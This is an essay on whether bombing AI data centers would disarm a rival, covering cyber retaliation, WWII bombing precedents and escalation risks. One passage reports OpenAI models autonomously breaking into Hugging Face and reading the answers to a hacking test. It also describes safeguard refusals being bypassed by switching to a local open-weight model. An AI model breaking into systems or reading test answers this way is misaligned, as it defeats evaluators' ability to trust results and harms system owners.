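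The group's earlier network consisted largely of small office and home routers. Hackers can use such devices to hide where an attack comes from and to route it from outside their own country, but the devices are much too weak to run a large model. Hijacked devices would therefore help a country reach its targets after a strike on its compute, but they would not replace the chips it had lost.

Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments knows how much damage Volt Typhoon could do. Getting into a utility's office network is much easier than controlling its pumps or breakers, and engineers may be able to switch to manual operation, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. In 2023, Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. Even so, *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026) argues that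 China has built its hacking forces partly to cause havoc in a war, and that the United States has neither the defenses nor a credible deterrent against them.

Planted access is also dangerous in a crisis, because a government that expects its rival to find the access soon may decide to use it before then.

AI can also build on a foothold someone else has gained. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in its tests, one model took advantage of a different model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A country that used its large data centers to break into many networks before a war could therefore exploit them afterwards with far fewer chips.

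### Models and machines outside the blast

If a victim did need AI after the strike, it could run an open-weight model on whatever servers survived. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with China's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

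However, a few months of progress can make a great difference against a hard target. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through Zero Energy, but its successor later the same year succeeded every time. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested China's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

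A rival that lost every copy of its strongest model might still be able to attack poorly defended hospitals and small companies, but not a well-protected bank. It would have much less choice of targets, even if it still had plenty of chips.

Some of the victim's computing may also be abroad. Chinese companies rent AI chips in other countries, and a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms had kept equipment and data center space in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared on routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking group (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). An attacker could close such sites in its own territory once it knew about them, but it could hardly bomb a data center in a neutral country to stop a hacker from renting a few servers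 there.

A cyber command's hackers would probably survive a strike on a commercial AI campus too, because they work elsewhere. They could use ordinary computers to carry out the attacks they had already prepared, but not many new ones. A military that had replaced most of its hackers with AI agents would have fewer people to fall back on.

### When losing compute would hurt

A strike would matter most to a country that planned to attack very many targets at once. If it wanted to hit 100,000 networks within seven hours, and each took as much computing as Zero Energy, it would need 800,000 chips. That is about half of what China would have left if it lost its three largest AI sites and everything it rents abroad. Businesses and other parts of the government would also want those chips.

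With only 50,000 chips, the country could carry out the same attacks in just under five days. The delay would give defenders time to study the first attacks, warn others and fix the flaws, so many of the later attacks would fail. If well-defended networks took ten times as much computing as Zero Energy, the campaign would last almost seven weeks. A large supply of chips is valuable here because it lets a country use its exploits everywhere before anyone can respond.

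The victim of a cyberattack also needs compute to protect itself. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and read the answers to one of OpenAI's hacking tests. Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analyzed the break-in largely with its own AI.

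Hugging Face first sent its logs to Claude models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A company without suitable hardware would have had to work more slowly by hand. After a strike on large data centers, many of the victim's companies and agencies could have to do the same while the attacker's models kept looking for ways into their systems.

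The attacker might then break into the networks that carry orders for fuel or troop movements, and weaken forces that had lost no computers to the bombs. *d* does not include this effect. It would be smaller if defenders had their own servers, since Hugging Face needed only enough chips to run one existing model. Defending a country's networks would take far more chips, but the work is spread over thousands of organizations, and a strike on five or ten campuses would miss most of their machines.

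### Estimating *e* and *c*

The value of *e* should be around 0.05 for damage from planted access, because people can do without AI there, though it might help them choose targets or repair a lost connection. For damage from new break-ins, *e* is probably between 0.6 and 0.9. That range is based on the share of the work that Claude did in 2025 and on people's ability to concentrate on the best targets. The overall *e* depends on how much of the damage each method would do.

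The table gives three cases for the first few weeks after a strike on a major power's largest AI sites. Its values are judgments based on this evidence, because nobody has measured them.

| | Mostly planted access | Half and half | Mostly new AI-run attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of damage from planted access | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *e* for new break-ins | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Overall *e* | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
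| *c* | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cyber retaliation lost (*e* × *c*) | 1% | 4% | 22% |

The low values of *c* reflect that an ordinary campaign needs few chips and that many places can supply them. The value of 0.3 is for a country that needs hundreds of thousands of chips at once, or that keeps its best model at only a few sites and has to fall back on a weaker one after a strike. That loss of quality is counted as lost compute.

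China today probably falls between the first two columns, given what American agencies say about Volt Typhoon and how widely China's chips are spread. A strike would then remove 1 to 4 percent of its cyber retaliation. Even in the last column, cyber forces that made up 15 percent of a country's retaliatory power would add only about 0.03 to *d*, roughly the same as in the earlier example. If the attacker ignored nuclear weapons, cyber forces would count for 37.5 percent and add about 0.08.

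These estimates could become outdated quickly. If the United States found and removed most of the planted access, China would have to rely on new break-ins, and its *e* could rise from below 0.4 to above 0.7 without any change in its technology. A test like Zero Energy, but with a skilled security team defending the network, would show whether AI agents can still win and how much more computing they need. If they need a hundred times more, large campuses would become essential to a national campaign, and *c* could rise well above 0.3. If an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra were released, *c* would fall, because hackers could run a model of that quality on any servers they still had.

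## The bombing of German and Japanese war industry as a precedent

Bombing a training cluster, like bombing an aircraft factory, stops a rival from making something new but leaves its existing weapons intact. In the 1930s, American air officers theorized that a modern economy depended on a few industries, such as oil, electric power and ball bearings, and that an army would have to stop fighting if bombers destroyed them. The Allies tried versions of this idea on Germany and Japan. In the European war, they dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs and lost more than 158,000 airmen.

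These attacks disarm an enemy only indirectly, because its forces can fight on with what the factories have already delivered. If they have a stock *S*, use *U* a month and receive only *P* a month from the damaged factories, their supplies will last for

*T* = *S* / (*U* − *P*)

months. An army that uses 100 tons of fuel a month and has 200 tons in storage can carry on for two months if production stops, or four months if production falls to 50 tons. If it can get by on 50 tons a month, it never runs out. The disarming share, *d*, is therefore close to zero the morning after the raid, and it may rise months later or not at all.

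In November 1944 the US Secretary of War set up a commission to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its investigators followed the Allied armies into Germany, collected records and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) condensed some 200 of the resulting studies, and a second summary, on Japan, followed in 1946. The War Department had run the bombing campaign and had an interest in its success, so the commission's accounts of failure deserve more trust than its claims of success.

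### Ball bearings and fighter planes

Most machines with turning parts need bearings, and about half of Germany's came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. On August 17, 1943, the Americans attacked the town with 200 bombers and lost 36. Its bearing output in September was 35 percent of the earlier level. On October 14 the Americans sent 228 bombers and lost 62, more than a quarter. They could not sustain such losses without long-range fighter escorts, so they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

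If the plants elsewhere kept working normally, Germany still had about two thirds of its usual supply in September (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.675). Each month's supply of bearings in storage could cover the shortfall for about three months. The Germans had substantial stocks, and they also redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings and spread production over more sites. The machine tools in the bombed plants had survived much better than the buildings. Output was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

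Germany may have come closer to a crisis than this suggests. Some factories sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to fetch bearings by the case. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that continued attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Speer liked to stress how narrowly his ministry had coped, but the Americans did stop bombing just when Germany most needed time.

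The attacks on aircraft factories had a similar result. Deliveries of the Me-109, Germany's standard single-engine fighter, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, partly because bad weather delayed test flights. In the last week of February 1944, bombers dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft plants. Yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. The industry had a lot of unused capacity, and a new emergency staff divided the work among hundreds of small plants that were much harder to bomb.

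The German air force lost control of the sky anyway, because American escort fighters were destroying its planes and killing its experienced pilots. The Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters a month in early 1944. By D-Day, according to German generals, only 80 operational planes were available to oppose the landings in France. The Survey could not account for all the fighters Germany built that summer, but suggested that many may have stayed on the ground for lack of fuel or pilots.

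### Fuel

All of Germany's aviation gasoline came from 16 synthetic fuel plants. Bombers made preliminary attacks on the plants on May 12 and 28, 1944, but the main attacks came after D-Day, June 6. Total synthetic fuel output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation gasoline output fell by 97 percent, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing and dispersing the plants. The largest, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But bombers attacked it 22 times in a year, dropping 18,328 tons of bombs, about 50 percent more than in the whole campaign against ball bearings. Leuna's output averaged 9 percent of capacity over that year.

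Even the bombing of Germany's fuel plants took months to weaken German forces, because they had about six months of fuel in reserve. They cut pilot training first. In December 1944, seven months after the first raid, Germany could still launch a major offensive in the Ardennes, though it was counting on capturing Allied fuel. When that failed, many tanks ran out of fuel. In February and March 1945, 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula could not move for lack of gasoline, and the Soviet army overran them.

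The fuel shortage crippled German tanks and aircraft but did not stop Germany from retaliating against cities. Germany fired V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets, which it called retaliation weapons, at Britain and Belgium until late March 1945, hitting London and Antwerp. The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, so it did not need aviation gasoline. According to the Survey, bombing the launch sites delayed the V-1 appreciably, but an attack on the main test center achieved little because production had already moved, some of it underground.

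### Japan

Japan was more vulnerable because it imported most of its raw materials by sea. It had 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping during the war, counting ships it built or captured, and lost the use of 8.9 million. Submarines accounted for 55 percent of that loss. Oil imports from the south began to fall in August 1943 and had stopped by April 1945. Production of even the most urgent weapons was falling by November 1944, before the heavy bombing of Japan began.

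The Survey estimated that the blockade alone would have cut Japan's war production to 40 to 50 percent below its peak by August 1945. Much of the bombing duplicated this damage, wrecking refineries that had no oil and steel mills that were short of ore. Industrial output in July 1945 was about 40 percent of its 1944 peak, but it is difficult to separate the effect of the bombing from that of the blockade.

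Japan's remaining forces were still dangerous. About 97 percent of its guns, shells and other military supplies were safe in dispersed or underground depots, and it had more than 9,000 planes available for suicide attacks. New pilots had about 100 hours of flying experience, down from at least 500 at the start of the war, partly because Japan lacked fuel for training. But a pilot who meant to crash into a ship needed little skill. Japan flew 2,550 such missions between October 1944 and the end of the Okinawa campaign, and nearly a fifth hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss. A country that cannot replace its weapons or train its crews properly may find a cruder way to use what it has left.

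### Why fuel disarmed and ball bearings did not

The three quantities in the formula explain the difference. Germany had stocks of both fuel and bearings, but tanks and aircraft burned fuel every day, while a bearing already in a machine could last for months or years. Engineers could also change their designs to need fewer scarce bearings, but they had no comparable way to fly a fighter without gasoline.

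Bearing production was also easier to restore than synthetic fuel production. Workers could move bearing machinery into other buildings, but a synthetic fuel plant was a large system of connected equipment, and Germany had not finished dispersing these plants or moving them underground when the war ended. Above all, the Allies kept attacking the fuel plants. The Survey concluded that no single attack had put an indispensable industry permanently out of action.

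Some industries also mattered because others depended on them. The synthetic fuel plants supplied much of Germany's nitrogen, and monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000 during 1944. Arms makers eventually had to add rock salt to the explosive in their shells to make it go further. Attacks on railways and canals, which the Survey considered the decisive blow to the German economy, cut off deliveries of coal, parts and finished weapons. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945.

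### Pape, Overy and O'Brien

Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much the bombing of industry contributed to victory. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape argued that air power makes a government give in by defeating its military strategy, and rarely by hurting civilians. He thought attacking factories could help only in a long war of attrition, because armies usually have enough supplies for a short one. In his account, Allied armies had to conquer Germany, and Japan surrendered because of the blockade, the threat of invasion and the Soviet attack in Manchuria.

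Richard Overy, a British historian, gave bombing more credit in *Why the Allies Won* (1995), arguing that rising production does not show that bombing failed, because output might have risen much faster without it. German officials calculated in January 1945 that bombing had left the previous year's output 35 percent below plan for tanks, 31 percent for aircraft and 42 percent for trucks. But governments often set plans they cannot meet. If the Survey's figure of 39,807 aircraft was 31 percent below plan, Germany had planned to build almost 58,000, though it lacked enough fuel and pilots for the ones it had.

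Overy's stronger argument is that bombing forced Germany to divert production to air defense. According to German testimony quoted in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), radar and signals equipment for use against bombers took up 50 to 55 percent of the electrical industry's arms capacity, and sights and other equipment for anti-aircraft guns took up a third of the optical industry. Those guns would have made excellent anti-tank weapons at the front. In *The Bombing War* (2013), Overy was more skeptical of the direct damage to the economy but still stressed this diversion.

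Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy at the University of St Andrews, goes further in *How the War Was Won* (2015). He argues that land battles destroyed a small part of what the warring countries produced, and that air and sea power won by eliminating equipment before it reached the front. They could keep factories from making a weapon, destroy it on its way to the front, or leave too little fuel to train its crew. Japan's aircraft losses fit this argument well. According to the Survey, Japan lost around 50,000 aircraft, more than 60 percent of them in training, delivery flights and other non-combat activities.

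The three scholars partly answer different questions. Pape asks what made governments surrender, while Overy and O'Brien ask what weakened their armed forces. Nothing in the wartime record suggests that bombing industry can take away a country's ability to hit back within days or weeks. Bombing mostly hurt forces that had to keep fighting long enough to need replacements.

Diversion may be the exception, since it can begin before an attack. A government that surrounds its AI campuses with air defense batteries has fewer to protect its air bases and missile launchers. If it moves batteries to the campuses in a crisis, it may make its retaliatory forces easier to destroy, even if nobody bombs the campuses.

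### Stocks, fuel and production in AI

Compute can fill all three of the roles that bearings, fuel and factories had in the 1940s. Trained models resemble stocks, except that using them does not deplete them. An army that copies a model onto a thousand drones still has the original, although the model loses value as the enemy adapts.

Inference is more like fuel, because chips have to do the work when somebody needs the answer. It is even harder to store than gasoline, since unused computing time can't be saved for later. A force can store only the results, such as a list of targets. If it loses its chips and can't find others, it loses their work immediately, without the months of delay that German fuel stocks provided.

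Training an AI model resembles producing new weapons, so destroying a training cluster is like destroying the factory for a weapon that the victim does not have yet.

The table applies the four conditions that separated fuel from ball bearings. Its entries are judgments about a large country with many data centers.

| | Trained models | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Do not run out | None, but results keep | Existing models fill the gap |
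| Substitutes | Published models | Smaller models, or people | Published or stolen models |
| Dispersal | As easy as copying a file | Good if other sites have spare chips | Possible, but slower |
| Would repeated attacks work? | Only if they reached every copy | Yes, but against many sites | Yes, if the attacker can keep finding the new sites |

A strike on compute is most likely to disarm a rival quickly by disrupting inference. But armed forces usually need only a small part of a country's chips, so the supply left after a strike (*P*) could easily exceed what they use (*U*). The main exceptions are forces that depend on a few secure sites or plan to run huge numbers of AI agents at once.

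The Allies never made Germany's power grid a main target, partly because they believed that Germany could replace lost power in one region with power from another. The Survey found that this was wrong. The grid was already badly stretched, and secret minutes record German officials' fears that the Allies would discover how vulnerable it was. A cloud whose sites all run near full capacity could also be unable to make up for lost sites, as Yandex learned when it lost three of its main data centers in four days.

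The length of the war determines which kind of loss matters. Suppose each side normally fields a new model every six months, and a strike stops one side's training for 18 months. In a ten-day war the victim would probably miss no new models, because it would fight with the ones it already had. In a three-year war it would miss three of six new models, and its rival would have a growing lead.

That lead could matter sooner than a lead in aircraft production did in the 1940s. The Zero Energy tests suggest that a few months of progress in hacking can turn constant failure into constant success. The loss of training might therefore matter in a war of several months, though it would still make almost no difference to retaliation in a war of days.

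### Data centers as strategic targets

O'Brien has since applied similar reasoning to the war in Ukraine. In a late September 2026 newsletter, *Second Try At* (O'Brien, 2026), he judged Russia's long-range attacks on Ukraine's economy and production to be its most effective campaign, ahead of its land offensive and its bombardment of civilians. After Ukraine bombed Yandex's data centers the next month, he predicted in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (O'Brien, 2026) that strategists would come to regard data centers as "an effective and legitimate strategic target". He also expects countries to attack them in conflicts short of war.

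One effect O'Brien has in mind is on information warfare, which he now considers far more important than tanks. He thinks Russia has gained more from influencing foreign politics than from its army. If that is right, servers that spread propaganda are a weapon, and destroying them disarms Russia a little. Russian bot traffic did fall after the strikes, but the evidence is thin because the strikes may not have caused the fall.

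O'Brien also takes Russia's efforts to play down the strikes as a sign that it is worried. But a government may also want its enemy to overestimate the damage. During the Second World War, the *New York Times* reported that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Hitler ordered officials not to contradict the report because he wanted the Allies to believe it. Plant records later showed that the British attacks of 1943 had reduced the region's steel output by about 10 percent.

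The main weakness in applying O'Brien's argument to deterrence is that disrupting civilian life does not by itself reduce a country's power to retaliate. The Yandex strikes interrupted taxi apps and digital wallets, but Russia kept launching drones and missiles. DIESL found that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector domains appeared to depend directly on Yandex. This count cannot rule out a hidden military customer, but it does not suggest that the Russian state depended on these buildings.

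*Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that when supply chains for data centers falter, the slowdown in computing weakens the US military's command and control. Its main example is an Amazon fault in October 2025 that set off more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banking, logistics and government operations. The example shows how far a failure can spread among civilian users, but it is poor evidence of how losing compute would affect a missile brigade.

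The claims about Russia's AI industry concern future production. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst in its headline, and The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that the industry was already short of chips and electricity. O'Brien could be right that such losses help decide a long war, even if they don't protect the attacker in the first month.

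### Where the comparison breaks down

AI compute is more concentrated than most of the industries the Allies bombed. Destroying Germany's five largest power stations would have removed 8 percent of its generating capacity, and removing half would have required destroying about 95 plants. In Epoch AI's incomplete database, the five largest AI sites hold 28 percent of the recorded capacity.

Attackers can also hit their targets far more often now than in the Second World War, when only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at specific targets in Germany fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A few modern drones can shut down a data center, while the campaign against Leuna took 6,552 bomber flights.

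AI computing equipment may be much harder to replace than German factory equipment was. German workers could repair a pipe or a lathe, but nobody can rebuild a burned AI chip, and most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories in Taiwan. A country that lost access to those factories might wait years for replacements. But an attacker can't assume that wrecking a building destroys the equipment inside. By Yandex's account, its supercomputers survived the strikes, as German machine tools did in ruined factories.

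These differences suggest that a single night of strikes could do more lasting damage to AI training than any raid did to German industry. But the Allies could bomb Leuna 22 times because Germany had no weapon powerful enough to deter them, whereas a nuclear-armed victim would still have one after every raid. If its engineers moved the surviving chips and began training again, the attacker would have to either let them continue or bomb a nuclear power a second time.

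## How a victim would retaliate: against data centers or by other means

A major power that had lost its largest AI campuses would still have most of its weapons and hackers. It would have to decide which to use, knowing that too weak a reply might invite a second strike and that too strong a reply might start a war far more damaging than the loss of the campuses.

### The choices, from quiet to catastrophic

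The table assumes that the attacker bombed data centers and nothing else.

| Reply | What carries it out | How much of that force the strike removed | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Insiders, agents, tampered parts | None | Weeks or months of delay, perhaps never explained |
| Cyberattack | Hackers, planted access, AI agents | Little, unless it relied on huge numbers of AI agents | Outages of hours or days, possibly longer |
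| Conventional strikes on data centers | Bombers, missiles, drones | None, since the targets don't move | About $38 billion per gigawatt, and years of rebuilding |
| Strikes on bases, ports or power plants | Bombers, missiles, drones | Little against fixed targets, more against mobile ones | Lives, aircraft and pressure to hit back |
| Nuclear threats | Missiles, bombers, submarines | None that public sources show | Fear, or a catastrophe if the threat is real |

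Covert sabotage lets both governments pretend it never happened. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea in the early 1950s, and Washington kept quiet about it. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that this kind of collusion helps keep wars limited. But secret retaliation is a poor warning, because the attacker may blame the damage on a faulty cooling pump and other rivals learn nothing from it. A public that has watched a data center campus burn on television will also want retaliation it can see. Recruiting an insider to carry out the sabotage can also take years.

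A cyberattack is quicker if the hackers are already inside the network. Governments have chosen cyberattacks when killing people seemed excessive. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump called off air strikes after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he said was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Instead, American hackers attacked computers that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on tankers.

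The United States could bomb an attacker's data centers more easily than China could. American stealth bombers and cruise missiles could reach Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. China would have more trouble hitting data centers in Texas or Tennessee. The Pentagon estimates that China's DF-27 missile has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, enough to reach Hawaii and Alaska but not Abilene or Memphis, and China built its longer-range missiles to carry nuclear warheads. China could use smuggled drones, as Ukraine did against Russia's bombers, but only if they were in the United States before the crisis. Otherwise, it might be limited to striking American-owned data centers in Asia.

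China could much more easily hit American bases in Japan and on Guam. But thousands of people live on those bases, and China would be killing soldiers after losing only buildings. Iran's warning before it fired at Al Udeid in 2025 suggests one way to reduce the risk of deaths, though a warning also gives the enemy time to move its aircraft.

### The case for answering in kind

Striking the attacker's own data centers is the easiest form of retaliation to explain, because the attacker can see what it is being punished for and roughly how much punishment to expect next time. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that governments tend to answer an attack with a similar kind of action, in proportion to the offense. He gave the example of August 1964, when American aircraft bombed North Vietnam's torpedo boat bases and an oil depot after reported attacks on two American destroyers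 in the Gulf of Tonkin.

This example is awkward now because historians have concluded that the second of the two reported attacks never took place. The neat reprisal also failed to keep the conflict small, and within seven months the United States was bombing North Vietnam continuously.

Replying in kind can also preserve a limit that both sides understand. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that enemies who can't negotiate tend to settle on simple limits. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although both had it. "No gas" was a rule anyone could recognize, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where. If an attacker breaks the rule against bombing data centers, the next simple rule might be to bomb only data centers, and a victim that replies in kind keeps to it.

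A third argument for retaliating against data centers is that, in a technology race, it can erase the attacker's lead. Suppose two rivals have 100 units of compute each, and one destroys 40 of the other's. The attacker now leads by 100 to 60. If the victim destroys 40 units in return, they are level again at 60 each, though both have lost compute relative to any third country that stayed out of the fight. Sinking a ship or blacking out a city instead would hurt the attacker but leave its lead intact.

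### How an attacker can prepare for it

An attacker can also prepare for retaliation it can predict. In the decision rule used earlier, the striker put the damage from full retaliation at 40 and its other losses at 5, so it attacked only if it feared a loss of more than 150. If it expects retaliation against its data centers alone, and values those at 20, the threshold falls to about 83. If it can also halve that damage by first copying its models and moving urgent work elsewhere, the threshold falls to 50. The attacker also chooses when to strike, so it can wait until it has just finished a training run of its own.

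Equal damage may also be impossible. By the estimates given earlier, Colossus 2 has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, while China's three largest AI sites have around 250,000 combined. If China destroyed Colossus 2 and the United States destroyed all three Chinese sites, the United States would still have lost almost six times as much compute as China. To destroy as much compute as it lost, the United States would have to eliminate about 82 percent of the AI compute in China, which Chinese leaders would not regard as a limited response. Counting chips may understate the harm to China, though, because export controls make its chips harder to replace.

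Some attackers hardly take part in the AI race and have little to lose. Iran kept threatening foreign data centers after a missile hit one of its own. Its threats can do harm even when it does not carry them out. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Iran has explicitly threatened the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, originally envisioned at ten square miles, and that the campus is reportedly under review.

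### The case for crossing domains

Cross-domain retaliation means answering with a different kind of weapon or against a different kind of target. It lets the victim fight where it is strong. When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, because the US Navy dominated the Caribbean.

Schelling saw another reason to retaliate in a different way from the original attack. An enemy that knows the reply will always resemble the offense can work out in advance what it stands to lose, whereas a different kind of reply makes it less confident that it understands the limits. That is useful to a victim whose rival has already accepted the loss of some data centers, but it is also dangerous because the rival may conclude that no limits are left.

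The American political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke developed the idea of cross-domain deterrence in their edited collection *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2019). They argue that the practice is old, but that new technologies have multiplied the possible combinations of means, and that different means suit different purposes. Troops stationed on an ally's soil show commitment because they can't easily leave. Ships and aircraft can go almost anywhere, which makes them useful in a fight but less convincing as a promise to stay. Cyber weapons depend on deception. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the enemy must know about a nuclear threat for it to work, but that revealing a cyber weapon may make it useless.

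A victim that wants to deter a second strike therefore has to consider whether it can reveal a threat without weakening it, as well as how much damage the reply would do. If it threatens to use its hackers' access to a power grid, the grid's owner will start looking for them, whereas it can openly move bombers within range of an air base.

Retaliation in another domain can also be peaceful. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets during a trade dispute, and some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop work within weeks. If China lost a data center campus to a strike, a similar embargo might be a better response than firing at Guam. It would hurt the attacker's industry, kill nobody and be easy to reverse.

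There is no agreed way to compare damage across domains. A government might consider a day's blackout in Chicago proportionate to the loss of a training cluster, while the people of Chicago, with hospitals on emergency power, consider it much worse. Retaliation in kind has this problem too, since "equal" damage could be measured in chips, money or months of delay, but the two sides are at least comparing the same kind of target. Lindsay and Gartzke treat the added uncertainty as a drawback of crossing domains. Having more ways to retaliate helps a victim find a usable threat, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to misjudge what it will provoke.

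### Would anyone risk nuclear war over a data center?

China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time or under any circumstances", and repeated the policy in a white paper in November 2025. Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to a conventional missile strike on a data center. The main doubt is whether China would keep it after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces or their command system.

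The United States has never made such a pledge. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The review's examples included attacks on U.S. or allied civilian infrastructure. AI campuses are infrastructure, so an attack on several of them could fit the description, depending on what "significant" means.

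The Biden administration's 2022 review left out those examples. It described deterring nuclear attack as the fundamental role of nuclear weapons, but added that they must also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Neither review mentions data centers or binds a president. Donald Trump, whose Pentagon wrote the 2018 review, is president again.

An attacker would have good reason to doubt that either country would deliberately use nuclear weapons over a data center. No one was hurt when Ukrainian drones shut down Yandex's Sasovo site, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). In 2019, Trump decided that 150 deaths would be too many in retaliation for a lost drone. A campus the size of Colossus 2 costs a few hundred times as much as that drone, but a nuclear attack could kill millions, and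 the country that struck the data center could still respond with its own nuclear arsenal.

By a rough calculation, the value of the building itself would justify little risk of nuclear war. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, Colossus 2 is worth about $47 billion. If a nuclear war would cost the United States $50 trillion, not counting deaths, the country should accept no more than about a 0.1 percent chance of one to save the campus. If it expected to lose ten such campuses unless it stood firm, it might accept a 1 percent chance.

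The calculation changes if the victim thinks it has lost more than property. *Against racing to AGI* discusses the common belief that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. A government that believed this might see the destruction of its compute as the first step toward losing its independence, which would make its nuclear threats more believable. But the paper expresses doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination. A strike that delayed a project by months would also leave the victim time for safer responses.

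The more serious argument for a nuclear danger is that each side could keep escalating in response to the other's last attack, without anyone calmly deciding that a data center is worth a nuclear war. Suppose the United States bombs Chinese data centers and China fires DF-26 missiles at an air base on Guam. The data centers no longer matter by this point, and the United States, having lost people and aircraft, hunts the remaining launchers. Some of China's DF-26s carry nuclear warheads, so the hunt destroys part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders begin to wonder how much of it will be left in a week.

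*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) takes a similar view of the general danger. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI. Barnett and Scher compare several possible futures. They rate the risk of war as high if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and as medium if the situation stays like today's. These ratings are judgments, and Barnett and Scher say that more research is needed on which methods of sabotage would cause escalation.

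The counterargument is that nuclear-armed countries have withstood heavy attacks on their own territory without using nuclear weapons. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2025. In May of that year, India and Pakistan hit each other's air bases, including one near the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear forces, and stopped within days. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to allow for a nuclear response to a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Ukraine has since sent thousands of drones a month across that border, but Russia has not used a nuclear weapon.

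This record is good evidence that a strike on a data center would not automatically lead to nuclear war, but much weaker evidence against a small risk of one. If each episode had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of ten in a row without it. None of these cases involved the United States and China, either.

Even a small risk of nuclear war should matter to the attacker. If the striker in the decision rule sees a 1 percent chance of a nuclear exchange that would cost it a further 1,000, its expected cost rises from 45 to 55, and the loss it must fear before attacking rises from 150 to about 183. At 5 percent, that loss rises to about 317. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The victim only has to convince the attacker that the crisis might get out of hand, not that it would choose nuclear war.

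### What Ukraine's reply achieved

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the clearest example so far of retaliation in kind. Meduza reports that Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies by the time Ukraine first struck Yandex. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes President Zelensky as saying that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion".

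Ukraine's retaliation in kind had limits. Russian strikes had just killed 29 people in Pryluky, five of them children, and more than 30 in Kramatorsk. Zelensky promised a response but said Ukraine would never target children. This is the kind of limit Schelling described, since it concerns who may be a target rather than how many bombs to drop.

Ukraine also struck targets other than data centers. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that on the day a Ukrainian drone maker announced the hit on Yandex's Kaluga site, the Ukrainian military announced strikes on two sites linked to missile launches and on a plant that makes components of cruise missile fuel. The Russian military would have seen these strikes as parts of one campaign.

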